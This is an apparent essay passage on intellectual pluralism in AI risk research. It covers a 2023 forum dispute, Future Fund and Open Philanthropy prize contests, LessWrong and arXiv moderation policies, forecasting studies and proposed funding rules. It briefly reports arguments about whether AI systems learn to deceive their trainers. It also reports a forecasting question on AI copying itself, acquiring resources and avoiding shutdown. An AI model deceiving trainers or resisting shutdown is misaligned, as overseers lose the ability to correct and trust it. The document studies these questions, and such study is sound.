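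John Halstead, whose work on climate change Cremer and Kemp had criticized, objected to the sentence "Differences are a strength". He wrote that, taken literally, it implies that the field needs more homophobes, more Trump supporters and more people who want China to invade Taiwan. He was sure the signatories didn't want that and suspected they wanted more left-wing environmentalism.

Futerman rejected the accusation of bad faith but accepted that "the tent has to stop somewhere", and he didn't want racists or homophobes in the community. He raised a harder case himself, asking why the field shouldn't include people who think God will bring about the apocalypse. He expected a more pluralistic community to negotiate its limits as it developed, and thought this would work better than setting them in advance.

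Halstead replied that a call for diversity without criteria has no content, because everyone already agrees that some kinds of diversity are good and others bad. Another commenter pointed out that it can be obvious that a community needs more of something before anyone knows how much more. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025), a paper on which ideas are worth pursuing, quotes a similar answer from Chang, who regards pluralism as a view about how many places there should be at the table, and the guest list as a separate question.

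Chang's answer is enough for someone arguing that a field is too uniform, but not for a funder with ten grants and two hundred applicants. *Rationally warranted promise* holds that criteria should be "sharp enough to recommend or condemn *something*". It proposes that evaluators decide how much they value different qualities in a theory, compare those weightings with past work they admire, and adjust each in light of the other. It predicts that their criteria will end up fairly similar because most evaluators admire the same achievements, such as Niels Bohr's model of the atom. Researchers who study extinction agree on few such successes, so their criteria may stay far apart.

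Futerman offered one usable criterion. He would exclude racists partly because racism keeps many people from joining the community and doing good work. This criterion follows from pluralism itself, and an organizer can apply it to the conduct of people in any camp. It doesn't determine whether to include a courteous person who expects a divine apocalypse. To decide that, the community needs a standard for evidence or for how people respond to objections, such as Feyerabend's distinction between cranks and respectable thinkers. The statement calls for "evidence-based insights", but its first argument is that evidence is scarce, so the phrase alone gives little guidance on whom to include.

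A list wouldn't solve every problem, because louder groups crowd out quieter ones. One commenter, who seemed to know CSER from the inside, wrote that it was meant to have room for many unorthodox approaches, but that outsiders mostly knew it for a more activist approach that much of the center was indifferent to or disagreed with. Futerman agreed that this was a danger, described himself as loud, and hoped that spreading funding power would help. The same could happen with critics of AI risk research. If a conference reserves two places for them, those places may go to people who write for newspapers rather than to someone who studies how hospitals adopt AI.

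### What the objectors accepted

The main objectors accepted much of the premise behind the call for pluralism but resisted extending it when nobody had stated the limits. They didn't deny that evidence is sparse or that a field can benefit from several approaches. Oscar Delaney opposed choosing people by demographic background over merit, but he supported a plurality of ideas and thought funders should take more risks on unorthodox research. Quinn was curious about new methods and wanted details. Futerman then listed some, including maps of how disasters cascade and studies of the organizations that create the most risk.

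Halstead made a pluralist argument for keeping EA as it was. He estimated that EA makes up less than 1% of the movements that try to do good and that nearly all the others lean left, so he argued that making it more like them in the name of diversity would leave the world with less variety. Feyerabend's argument for protecting minority views supports him. But a view can be common in the world and still have no chance of a grant in a field where a few donors supply much of the money. Halstead's argument is a good reason to let a movement keep its character, but a poor one to let it decide what a whole academic field may study. Futerman said repeatedly that the statement was about the field.

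None of this shows that the objectors held a double standard, because in the thread none of them defended speculative alignment research as a hedge. Halstead was himself somewhat critical of AI risk research. He sympathized with complaints that little of it had been peer reviewed, and saw little value in another blog post on AI unconnected to published work.

### Whether the signatories met their own standard

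Halstead's suspicion about the signatories' motives has a counterpart in economics. *Strategic Pluralism and Monism in Heterodox Economics* describes economists who defend pluralism while their school is weak but hope to make that school the new orthodoxy. One test is whether they would still want rivals after winning. Anders Sandberg's signature counts somewhat against the suspicion, because he is a well-known transhumanist from Bostrom's own institute and had little reason to want the techno-utopian approach driven out. An agent foundations researcher who asks for tolerance should also be asked whether they would still want rivals if agent foundations became dominant.

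The signatories were less pluralist in practice. The statement names neglected disciplines, such as anthropology and peace studies, but no neglected political views. When a commenter asked how the community could attract more conservatives, Futerman at first resisted dividing politics into left and right, but he did propose a theory of existential risk based on the conservative thinker Edmund Burke. Seven of the eighteen signatories gave affiliations at Oxford or Cambridge, the kind of concentration that Cremer and Kemp had complained about. Futerman admitted that the group was probably more homogeneous than he would like.

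Futerman also doubted whether "pure technical alignment", pursued separately from AI strategy, would gain much from being fully part of the field. Agent foundations fits that description. He was unsure, expected many signatories to disagree and wanted the two fields to keep talking. Still, he was the main author of a call for pluralism and was inclined to place agent foundations outside the field, so a researcher in agent foundations could reasonably ask him for the criteria that quinn had wanted.

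### After the thread

The thread is good evidence of which objections people raised and how Futerman answered them, but not of what the community believes. Forum voters are self-selected, votes from established users count for more, and some people may have voted against a statement because it was vague. The discussion also can't show how the objectors would treat a specific proposal from a critic if they had money to give.

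Little public evidence suggests that the signatories later agreed on limits. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. That year Cremer and Kemp republished their paper as a chapter in an open-access book, so the critique is at least part of the field's literature.

The closest follow-up is a statement of principles that CSER (2024) published in March. It calls for contrasting views but also for high standards of evidence and reasoning. Its 27 supporters included three of the 2023 signatories. Kemp signed it, as did Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the field, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book Kemp and Cremer had criticized at length.

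The new statement partly resolves a tension that Futerman admitted in 2023. Commenters had asked how he could want both more careful use of peer review and more respect for non-experts. CSER says that scientific methods and peer review are essential for identifying a threat, but that everyone should have a say in how society responds.

The 2024 statement also gives two examples of what the field should avoid: past predictions that hundreds of millions of people were doomed to starve, and warnings that humanity was degenerating. Both led to campaigns that did great harm to people judged unfit to make their own decisions about having children. In the 2023 discussion, Futerman acknowledged that such ideas could gain ground in a more pluralistic field, and that critics had faulted his statement for not condemning eugenics. The 2024 statement is clearer about these dangers, but it drops the request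 to spread power over funding.

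## What funders, juries, moderators and collaborators have done

Funders regularly turn down applications and moderators regularly reject posts, which nobody in the 2023 forum discussion had to do. Their decisions are better evidence of how far their tolerance extends than anything they write about it. Some funders have paid people to argue against them, and moderators have had to decide how many strangers' theories they have time to read.

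### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, published its estimates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can. It gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. If AGI arrived by 2070, the fund thought there was a 15% chance that people would lose control of it and either go extinct or lose most of their future potential. The fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved one of these estimates past a threshold in either direction, and $1.5 million for larger changes.

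The thresholds weren't equally hard to reach. One way to compare them is by odds. A probability of 15% is odds of 15 to 85, and the strength of a piece of evidence is the factor by which it should multiply or divide those odds.

| Estimate and prize | Threshold for lowering it | Threshold for raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe if AGI arrives (15%), $500,000 | 7%, which divides the odds by 2.3 | 35%, which multiplies them by 3.1 |
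| Catastrophe if AGI arrives (15%), $1.5 million | 3%, which divides the odds by 5.7 | 75%, which multiplies them by 17 |
| AGI by 2043 (20%), $500,000 | 10%, which divides the odds by 2.25 | 45%, which multiplies them by 3.3 |
| AGI by 2043 (20%), $1.5 million | 3%, which divides the odds by 8.1 | 75%, which multiplies them by 12 |

By this measure, skeptics could win with weaker evidence than people who thought the fund was too complacent. But the skeptics had to persuade a fund that had already considered the question and disagreed with them. FTX went bankrupt that November, before the deadline, and the fund never paid the prizes.

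Open Philanthropy praised the Future Fund's openness to criticism and announced a contest of its own. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a foundation that mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is probably the largest funder of AI safety research, so its treatment of critics matters more than that of most funders. Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest drew 135 submissions and that six of them won a total of $225,000.

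One of the two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an argument from interest rates. In a standard economic model,

r = ρ + γg,

where r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the expected growth in what people consume, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and ρ is how much they discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it. Let γ be 1, ρ 1% and g 2%, so that r is 3%. If people expected AI to raise growth to 30% a year, they would see little point in saving, and r would have to rise to 31% to persuade them. If they expected a 10% chance of extinction each year, they would also save less, and r would rise to about 13%. Long-term rates in early 2023 were below 2%, so investors apparently expected neither. The argument is only as good as the investors' judgment, and its authors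 pointed out that anyone who disagreed with the market could bet against it.

The other first prize went to Quintin Pope, who disputed the comparison with evolution that Soares uses to argue for a sharp left turn. Pope argued that human abilities jumped because people began to pass on knowledge through culture, which evolution could not do. AI developers already pass on what one system has learned to the next, so he saw no reason to expect a similar jump.

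David Wheaton argued that, by default, an AI system is very unlikely to learn to deceive its trainers, because it would probably understand what they want before it had long-term goals of its own to hide. Michael Cohen argued that systems trained only to imitate people are probably safe. Alex Bates argued that an average estimate of the danger can mislead, because a few very pessimistic combinations of assumptions raise it while most combinations imply a much smaller risk. Zach Freitas-Groff used historical comparisons to derive starting probabilities for an AI takeover.

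Four of the six winners argued that AI is less dangerous than many alignment researchers think, or that one of the arguments for the danger fails. A fifth argued that investors don't expect transformative AI soon. Freitas-Groff's entry is harder to classify. None of the six titles indicates an argument that AI is more dangerous or will arrive sooner.

Open Philanthropy also gave a $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, for what Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts. The superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but the prize was still sensible because their forecasts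 were precise enough for anyone to discover the error.

These prizes are good evidence that Open Philanthropy welcomes criticism of its estimates, but there is less evidence that the criticism changed what it did. Schukraft writes that the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a view they rejected. He doesn't mention any estimate or grant that changed because of the criticism.

Both contests also asked only when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe, so neither invited the argument that the money should go to work on surveillance harms instead. A funder that applied pluralism evenly would also offer a prize for the best argument that it had chosen the wrong problem. A foundation that supports AI ethics could do the same for the best argument that it should spend part of its budget on preventing extinction.

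### What the grants support

Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving" that the organization should fund unlikely ideas. He compared philanthropy to investing in start-ups, where one enormous success can make up for many failures. Ten grants of $1 million each would still be a bargain if nine achieved nothing and the tenth did $100 million worth of good. His example was Katharine McCormick, who paid for much of the early research on the contraceptive pill.

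Karnofsky wrote that the foundation wouldn't require strong evidence or the agreement of experts before making a grant, and that it didn't expect to be able to justify every decision fully in writing. He thus rejected the demand for empirical evidence as a general rule. His reasoning could support a long shot from any camp, but it isn't a basis for choosing among them. The foundation's staff choose, with advice from people they trust, and someone outside those circles may struggle to be considered at all.

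In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked outside researchers to review some papers by MIRI, the institute that developed agent foundations. Most were unimpressed, and Open Philanthropy also had strong reservations, but it still gave MIRI $500,000. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had written an enthusiastic review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. In 2020 it gave about $7.7 million over two years.

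The foundation treated speculative theory patiently. It began with a modest grant despite unfavorable reviews, gave much more after a theoretical result impressed a competent outsider, and never required an experiment. To apply the same policy evenly, it would give a modest first grant to a critic whose work its reviewers disliked, then look for an outsider who could judge the resulting work.

Open Philanthropy's newer grants lean towards experiments. In February 2025 it said it expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety research and listed 21 areas of interest. Most involved experiments on language models, but the list also included mathematical work on what neural networks tend to learn and ambitious new ideas about aligning superintelligence. Theorists and experimenters could both apply, but someone who thought the whole program rested on a mistake could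 not, and would have had to hope for a prize instead. The 2023 prizes totaled $300,000, less than 1% of that $40 million.

That comparison leaves out the Forecasting Research Institute, which received two grants worth $6.3 million over three years. The institute pays skeptics and worried experts to make predictions that anyone can check later, though it isn't itself a critic of AI risk research. These grants are a larger and more useful commitment to finding out who is right than a single contest.

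Open Philanthropy claims to be pluralist. Its policy, which Karnofsky called worldview diversification, is to put substantial money behind each worldview it finds highly plausible, even when one of them would seem to justify spending everything on a single cause. It has therefore supported malaria prevention and farm animal welfare alongside work on AI catastrophe. But these worldviews differ mainly over whose interests matter and how much to trust speculative arguments. The policy doesn't guarantee anything to people who disagree about what AI will do. If the foundation extended it to them, it would set aside money for the normal-technology view, as it does for animal welfare.

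Foundations closer to AI ethics have different aims. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and others gave $3.7 million to start Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. In October 2025 MacArthur, Ford, the Omidyar Network, Mozilla and six other foundations announced Humanity AI, a commitment of $500 million over five years. They want to give ordinary people more influence over AI, and they named democracy, education, culture, work and security as priorities. A commitment of that size weakens any suggestion that concern about superintelligence has left AI ethics without wealthy supporters.

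The Humanity AI foundations present their funding as a social mission and don't claim to be hedging between theories of AI. They can therefore turn down an agent foundations proposal without inconsistency, unless they also argue that every funder of AI research should support a variety of views. The same applies to alignment funders who claim only to be preventing a catastrophe.

### How LessWrong screens newcomers

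Much of the writing on agent foundations appears on LessWrong, so the forum's moderators help decide which theories alignment researchers encounter. In 2023, when many people interested in AI were arriving, the moderators announced in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that newer users should expect heavier moderation. They would hide new users' comments until a moderator approved them, and users would need a little karma, the points earned when others vote for their contributions, before they could vote. The moderators described the site as a well-kept garden with more opinionated standards than most of the internet.

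They explained their standards in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. A moderator reviews every new user's first post or comment. The common reasons for rejecting one include these:

- It makes only elementary points about AI, without good reasoning, a new idea or new evidence.
- It doesn't address earlier discussion that many readers already know.
- It doesn't define its terms clearly, make predictions or express uncertainty, preferably in numbers.
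- Its premises are very strange and the author hasn't justified them, or its conclusions don't follow.

None of these reasons prohibits users from defending a particular conclusion. They are fairly close to Feyerabend's distinction between cranks and respectable thinkers, because a strange premise is acceptable if the author justifies it. The first version of the two-page proof about deception would fail, but a revision that answered the obvious counterexample would have a better chance.

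The moderators also publish what they reject, usually with an explanation. They write that they are fallible and often disagree with each other, and that readers can look through the rejections for good posts they missed. Few journals or funders do anything similar. One reader gained respect for the moderators after finding, among the rejections, a video message addressed to Eliezer Yudkowsky and a post by someone who heard voices at night.

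Some of the standards are still harder for outsiders to meet. A sociologist who wants to argue that alignment researchers misunderstand power would first have to read what those researchers have written about it. That is a reasonable request, but it takes time, and regular users have already done most of the reading. The preference for numbers also favors one style of argument. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately don't give probabilities of catastrophe, so a newcomer who wrote as they do might have to explain the lack of probabilities before a moderator accepted the post.

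The forum allows criticism. Pope and Wheaton both published versions of their prize-winning essays there. Each knew the arguments he was attacking and wrote in a style familiar to the regulars. A fair test would compare how often moderators reject first posts that support the forum's usual views with how often they reject equally careful first posts that oppose them. The public log makes part of that test possible, although someone would have to judge the quality of each post without knowing the moderators' decisions.

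### Machine-written posts

By 2025, LessWrong was receiving more and more posts that looked as if a language model had written them. That March, its moderators published *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, which prohibited first-time writers from using any AI-generated text. Established users could use AI help if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result, and spent at least one minute on every 50 words.

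The policy made an unusual exception for AI agents, which may post without a human collaborator if they have information that isn't widely known and have carefully concluded that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. This gave such an agent more rights than a newcomer with an AI-written theory. The exception makes sense to people who think a warning from an AI system might one day prevent a catastrophe. It also shows how the high-stakes argument can shape a forum's rules, since someone who expects AI to be a normal technology would hardly think of including it.

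The moderators changed the rules again in 2026. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* they admitted that they had enforced the old policy "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users", and called this bad. Authors now have to put AI-written passages in labeled blocks. The site automatically rejects any post whose text outside those blocks scores too high on an AI detector, no matter who wrote it. The moderators also warned new users that a first post that was mostly labeled AI text would probably be rejected.

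Applying one detector to everyone is more even-handed than trusting people with good reputations, but reputation still matters. A well-known researcher explained in the comments that he dictates rough drafts, has a language model rewrite them and edits the result. Moderators replied that the posts he had linked were fine, partly because they didn't read like typical machine writing. He had earned some trust with years of good work. A newcomer who used the same method would have no such record, and might not learn that they could ask for permission.

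The Effective Altruism Forum had asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some who had barely used it wrote needless disclosures, while others claimed to have carefully edited text they had hardly touched. In July 2026, the Forum therefore began to label posts automatically according to an AI detector's score. Labels protect unusual ideas better than rejection does because they leave more of the decision to readers, but readers then have to spend time judging whether a post is any good.

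### Two papers a month

Scientific archives have the same problem on a larger scale. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without formal peer review, relies on volunteer moderators. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In September 2026 it also received almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions.

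On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Its moderators had previously limited only the rare person who submitted far more than anyone could normally write. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out good practice. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, careful authors sometimes had to wait days or weeks.

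According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, 4% more than in September. Nobody knows how many it would have received without the cap on submissions per author. Such a cap can't reduce the total much when most of the growth comes from people who submit one or two papers each.

This rule is the most neutral about content of the screening rules discussed here. An alignment theorist, a critic of alignment research and whoever wrote the two-page proof may each submit two papers a month. The rule mainly affects people who write very quickly, and it will barely affect agent foundations researchers because they publish so few papers.

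Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's limit on submissions ties the pace of science to how much time its volunteers have, when someone with AI tools can now get from one question to the next in days. Rejected papers also count toward the limit, so an author with an unusual idea takes a risk by submitting it. She disclosed that she told an AI system her complaints, had it organize them into a blog post, and then argued with it and revised the draft. Her post makes a serious point, but LessWrong would probably reject a new user's post written this way.

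An earlier arXiv rule was less neutral in its effects. In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that hadn't already passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to produce. The Decoder notes that the change didn't affect ordinary research papers, including those about technology's effects on society. The rule therefore spared papers that prove a theorem about FairBot or audit a hiring system. Essays arguing that AI is a normal technology, like essays predicting a catastrophe, are much closer to position papers. The rule thus made it harder to post broad arguments on arXiv, and the normal-technology view is largely a broad argument.

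SocArXiv, a social science archive, went further. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that it turned away papers about AI models and "theories about the future of AI" for about three months from November 2025, to relieve its moderators and give them time to write a policy. It considered empirical social science about AI in society case by case and made exceptions for papers that peer-reviewed journals had already accepted.

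In practice, the pause applied the empirical demand to everyone who wrote about AI. It excluded speculation from every camp but left room for studies of how AI affects people now, which is where AI ethics is strongest. This isn't evidence of bias, because a social science archive has good reason to prefer social science. Alex Hanna, the sociologist who had written with Emily Bender that much AI research was junk science, helped draft the later policy. Her involvement doesn't show that the policy is unfair, but an evenly pluralist archive would also seek a drafter who takes speculative theories seriously.

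### When theories cost almost nothing

Feyerabend wanted scientists to invent more theories at a time when inventing one took months or years. Anyone can now get twenty theories of machine consciousness from a language model in a morning, so the limit is how much attention people can give them.

Suppose a community used to produce 100 theories a year, of which five were good, and its reviewers had time to read all of them. With AI, it produces 1,000 theories a year, of which ten are good, but the reviewers can still read only 100. If they choose at random, they will find one good theory a year on average, instead of five. To do better, they have to choose what to read using quick clues such as the author's reputation or a familiar vocabulary, and these clues favor people who already belong to the community.

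arXiv receives far more submissions. If a moderator spent half an hour on each paper, September's submissions would have taken about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work. This workload explains why even people who like strange ideas end up limiting them.

Feyerabend's reason for valuing rival theories still applies, but it doesn't justify having as many as possible. No number of roughly sketched theories could have done what the kinetic theory did for the study of Brownian motion. Under present conditions, proliferation is worth encouraging when people work out the new theories in detail and compare them with their rivals.

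AI has also made it harder to tell who has done that work. A LessWrong commenter described writing something yourself as proof of effort that AI can largely destroy. The person who wrote the two-page proof can now have a language model answer every objection and produce ten revised versions in an afternoon. He may look like a respectable thinker while understanding none of the revisions. LessWrong tries to deal with this by requiring authors to vouch for their posts. A moderator or reader can then ask an author a question and see whether he can answer it.

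Some kinds of work have become easier to check. A computer can verify a proof written in a suitable language, so nobody has to follow every step, although somebody still has to decide whether people can learn anything interesting about AI from the theorem. Agent foundations can benefit from this more than its rivals, because no program can verify that electricity is the right comparison for AI, or that residents have a legitimate complaint about a camera. An archive that accepted computer-checked proofs but no other speculative work would therefore favor agent foundations, even if its rule applied to every camp.

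### Who works with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how often AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category.

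Roytburg and Miller's collection contained almost as many papers purely on safety (2,874) as purely on ethics (2,959), plus 609 on a mixture of the two. Their "safety" category includes a good deal of research on making today's systems robust, which has little to do with catastrophe, so these counts don't refute the AI Futures Project's claim that papers on bias far outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment.

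Some of their findings make the divide look deeper than it is. They emphasize that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two communities. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few well-connected people hold most research networks together, so this is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular. The share of safety and ethics authors who could reach each other in five steps or fewer is better evidence. It was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% under random labels, a real but not enormous gap. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields.

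Writing separately is compatible with pluralism, and in Zollman's simulations loose connections sometimes help. Co-authorship also doesn't measure whether people read each other's work or review it fairly. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts, so they probably missed most of agent foundations. To learn whether the two fields tolerate each other, we would need to know what happens when safety researchers review ethics papers and ethics researchers review safety papers.

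In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half skeptical, and had them spend eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, while the worried participants were experts on AI or its risks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates didn't credit the other side's arguments for the change.

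The institute found that the two groups mostly understood each other and had broadly similar expectations for what would happen by 2030. They disagreed about the longer run and about how to reason when evidence is scarce. Skeptics thought such an extreme prediction needed very strong evidence, and that the world usually changes more slowly than people expect. The worried participants thought building something more capable than people was dangerous enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who called it safe.

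The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was an independent finding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this was true would, on average, have closed only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap. The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The skeptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%.

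Both sides were paid, patient and polite, yet their forecasts still differed by a factor of more than 150. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes a fair hearing will produce agreement, but it is also a good reason to keep funding both sides, since neither could show that the other was unreasonable. However, only people who disagreed about catastrophe took part. A more even version would also have asked the forecasters questions chosen by AI ethics researchers, such as how many people will lose a job or a benefit by 2030 because of a faulty automated decision.

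A smaller group made more progress by looking for agreement instead of trying to change minds. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in *Asterisk* magazine with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that today's AI systems shouldn't control anything critical, and that governments should watch for an AI company secretly automating its own research.

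Much of the dispute between them is therefore about whether and when strong AGI will arrive. Two of the best-known skeptics of superintelligence have endorsed the claim that nobody has solved alignment, which an alignment researcher can cite when applying for funding. In return, the forecasters accepted that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, which a normal-technology author can cite when somebody proposes to stop it. Neither concession settles whether agent foundations is a promising approach to alignment.

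All five authors already agreed that the future of advanced AI was the subject worth discussing. Nobody from AI ethics took part. Gebru or Bender, for example, might have begun by disputing the title. Still, AI ethics researchers have for years demanded several of the measures the five support, such as more openness from AI companies.

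## Rules that would hold every camp to one standard

Open Philanthropy paid critics through a contest and LessWrong wrote rules for newcomers, but neither was trying to judge every camp in the AI debate by one standard. A foundation that wanted to could build its policy from ideas philosophers have already worked out. The five rules here suit a funder that supports research on AI's whole future. They also bind anyone who asks for money on pluralist grounds, because they have claimed that the field gains from many competing lines of research, whichever is right.

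### Ask the same question at the same stage

An applicant may want to work on an idea, persuade others to believe it, or have a government act on it. Reviewers should establish which, then ask the same question of everyone with the same aim. For a request to work on an idea, they should ask whether the work could teach people enough to justify its cost. For an attempt to persuade others, they should ask whether the evidence favors the idea over its rivals. For a request for government action, they should ask whether the evidence is strong enough given who would suffer if the idea is wrong, and whether somebody accountable to those people has approved the action.

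The higher bar for policy comes from the argument from inductive risk, by which scientists should want more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* traces this argument to the philosopher Richard Rudner in 1953. The requirement of public approval comes from Brown, who thinks an inquiry that will guide policy needs public authorization and should reopen earlier results instead of taking them for granted. Research that mainly interests specialists can stay fairly autonomous, in Brown's view, because it has no immediate authority over anyone else.

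A critic can object that the stages aren't separate, because judgments about harm enter research long before anyone drafts a law. In Heather Douglas's example, researchers studying the effects of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, have to decide how to classify borderline tissue samples. Counting them as diseased makes dioxins look more dangerous and may lead to needless rules for industry, while counting them as healthy may leave people exposed to a poison. Brown argues that scientists can't leave such judgments to officials by reporting only the facts, because the facts they report would already contain those judgments.

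Researchers can't remove these judgments, but they can disclose the important ones. An auditor of a benefits system can report how the result changes if a three-week delay in payment counts as harm, and officials can then decide whether to count it. This works only for choices the auditor notices.

### Protect conduct, whatever the conclusion

A line of research should keep its protection as long as its researchers develop it, state its difficulties and answer informed critics. For individuals, this is Feyerabend's 1964 distinction between the respectable thinker and the crank. The philosopher Helen Longino has a similar standard for communities. She argues that evidence supports a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, and that the only check on these is criticism from other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she sets a community four conditions:

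1. It provides places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
2. Its members' beliefs change over time in response to that criticism.
3. It judges work by public standards.
4. It treats every perspective as able to contribute, although people can lose equal standing if they fail to engage with criticism or respond to it.

An alignment forum or an AI ethics conference could publish and praise its critics and then carry on as before. It would provide a place for criticism but fail the condition about changing beliefs.

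Levisohn (2001), in *Inclusion and Objectivity*, opens a discussion of Longino's theory with the hard case of the few researchers who denied that HIV causes AIDS. By Longino's conditions, scientists should have heard them out in the 1980s, when the evidence was newer. By the late 1990s, drugs that attack the virus had sharply reduced deaths. Regardless of their number, dissidents who repeated their old arguments without explaining this had lost their claim to equal standing.

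The philosopher Anna Leuschner objects that Longino's standard is circular. A community needs objective standards to decide which perspectives to include, but its standards are objective only if it already includes the relevant perspectives. In practice, the insiders' standards may exclude outsiders. An alignment forum may dismiss a sociologist who doesn't give probabilities, and an AI ethics journal may dismiss a mathematician who doesn't discuss power. Leuschner would settle who belongs through case-by-case political decisions, such as hiring quotas.

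Eigi (2019), in *How to think about shared norms and pluralism without circularity*, argues that members of a community need to treat each other's claims as requiring an answer, but don't need to share beliefs or methods. Eigi's example is a 2005 assessment of climate change in the Arctic. Indigenous peoples contributed knowledge of snow, ice and seasonal weather, reviewed and wrote parts of the report, and chose how involved to be in each chapter. Nobody expected them to know everything a climate scientist knows. Eigi also warns that a political decision to invite outsiders isn't enough, since experts can invite people and then ignore them.

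On this reading, an informed critic is anyone who raises a substantive difficulty, whatever vocabulary they use. Somebody still has to decide whether a researcher's reply addresses the difficulty. A funder could ask the critic and a reader from a third camp to judge, and publish both opinions if they differ.

### Say who may apply, and pay some critics

A funder should announce, before anyone applies, whether people who reject its central problem are eligible. If its aim is broad, it should set aside some money, perhaps 5%, for critics of its premise. The commenters who demanded a list from Gideon Futerman in 2023 wanted such an announcement. Feyerabend makes the case for paying critics in a short manuscript he probably wrote in the early 1990s. Shaw, Elliott and Oliveira publish it with a commentary in *On Feyerabend's "On the Responsibility of Scientists"*.

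Feyerabend writes that once scientists knew the structure of DNA, young biologists all rushed into molecular biology, where the prizes and well-paid jobs were, and neglected the rest of biology even though there was still truth to find there. When a popular program meets an area it can't explain, its supporters ask for more time and money. An unpopular rival may explain that area in its own terms and show that the supporters' hopes were unreasonable, as Copernicus did for astronomers who were still adding circles to the old model of the planets. Shaw and colleagues find this argument hard to reconcile with Feyerabend's frequent claim that defeated programs can come back. A funder needs only the weaker claim that a rival gives it something to compare with the popular program's promises.

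A funder that announces its boundary can still draw it unfairly. Shaw points out that every funder has to decide which proposals fall within its remit, and that bias enters here too. Some studies find that topic choice is a major reason some demographic groups get less research money than others. Announcing the boundary doesn't remove this bias, but it lets people challenge the boundary and stops the funder from moving it when an inconvenient applicant appears. The funder might also choose weak critics, which it can guard against by letting the critics' own camp nominate them.

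### Keep one camp from controlling the money

If alignment researchers review every proposal, they will probably favor alignment research. Reviewers are inconsistent even when no camps are involved. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an analysis of 620 successful Australian grants, 59% of which would sometimes have failed with different reviewers.

Shaw proposes a lottery in which reviewers would remove the cranks and give everyone else an equal chance, because he thinks nobody can reliably rank new ideas by their future value. Other lottery designs let reviewers accept the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots for those in between. The political theorist Barbara Goodwin objects that some proposals just outside the middle group will be there by mistake. Widening the group to include them creates new mistakes at its edges, and repeating this eventually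 puts everybody in the draw. Shaw would still exclude the cranks, since he thinks reviewers can recognize most of them.

A pure lottery would make tenacity difficult. If one proposal in five wins each round, a program that needs four grants in a row has one chance in 625 of getting them. Shaw would therefore keep separate money for established programs. He argues that reviewers do better with these programs because the programs' next steps are easier to predict.

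To balance new programs against old ones, Shaw turns to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). Peirce thought that hypotheses come in great numbers and that testing each one takes time, energy and money, so scientists should choose what to test by how much they can learn for the resources spent. He called this the economy of research. His example was the chemist William Hyde Wollaston, who made important discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray. Later, a thousand chemists with elaborate equipment couldn't produce results as interesting.

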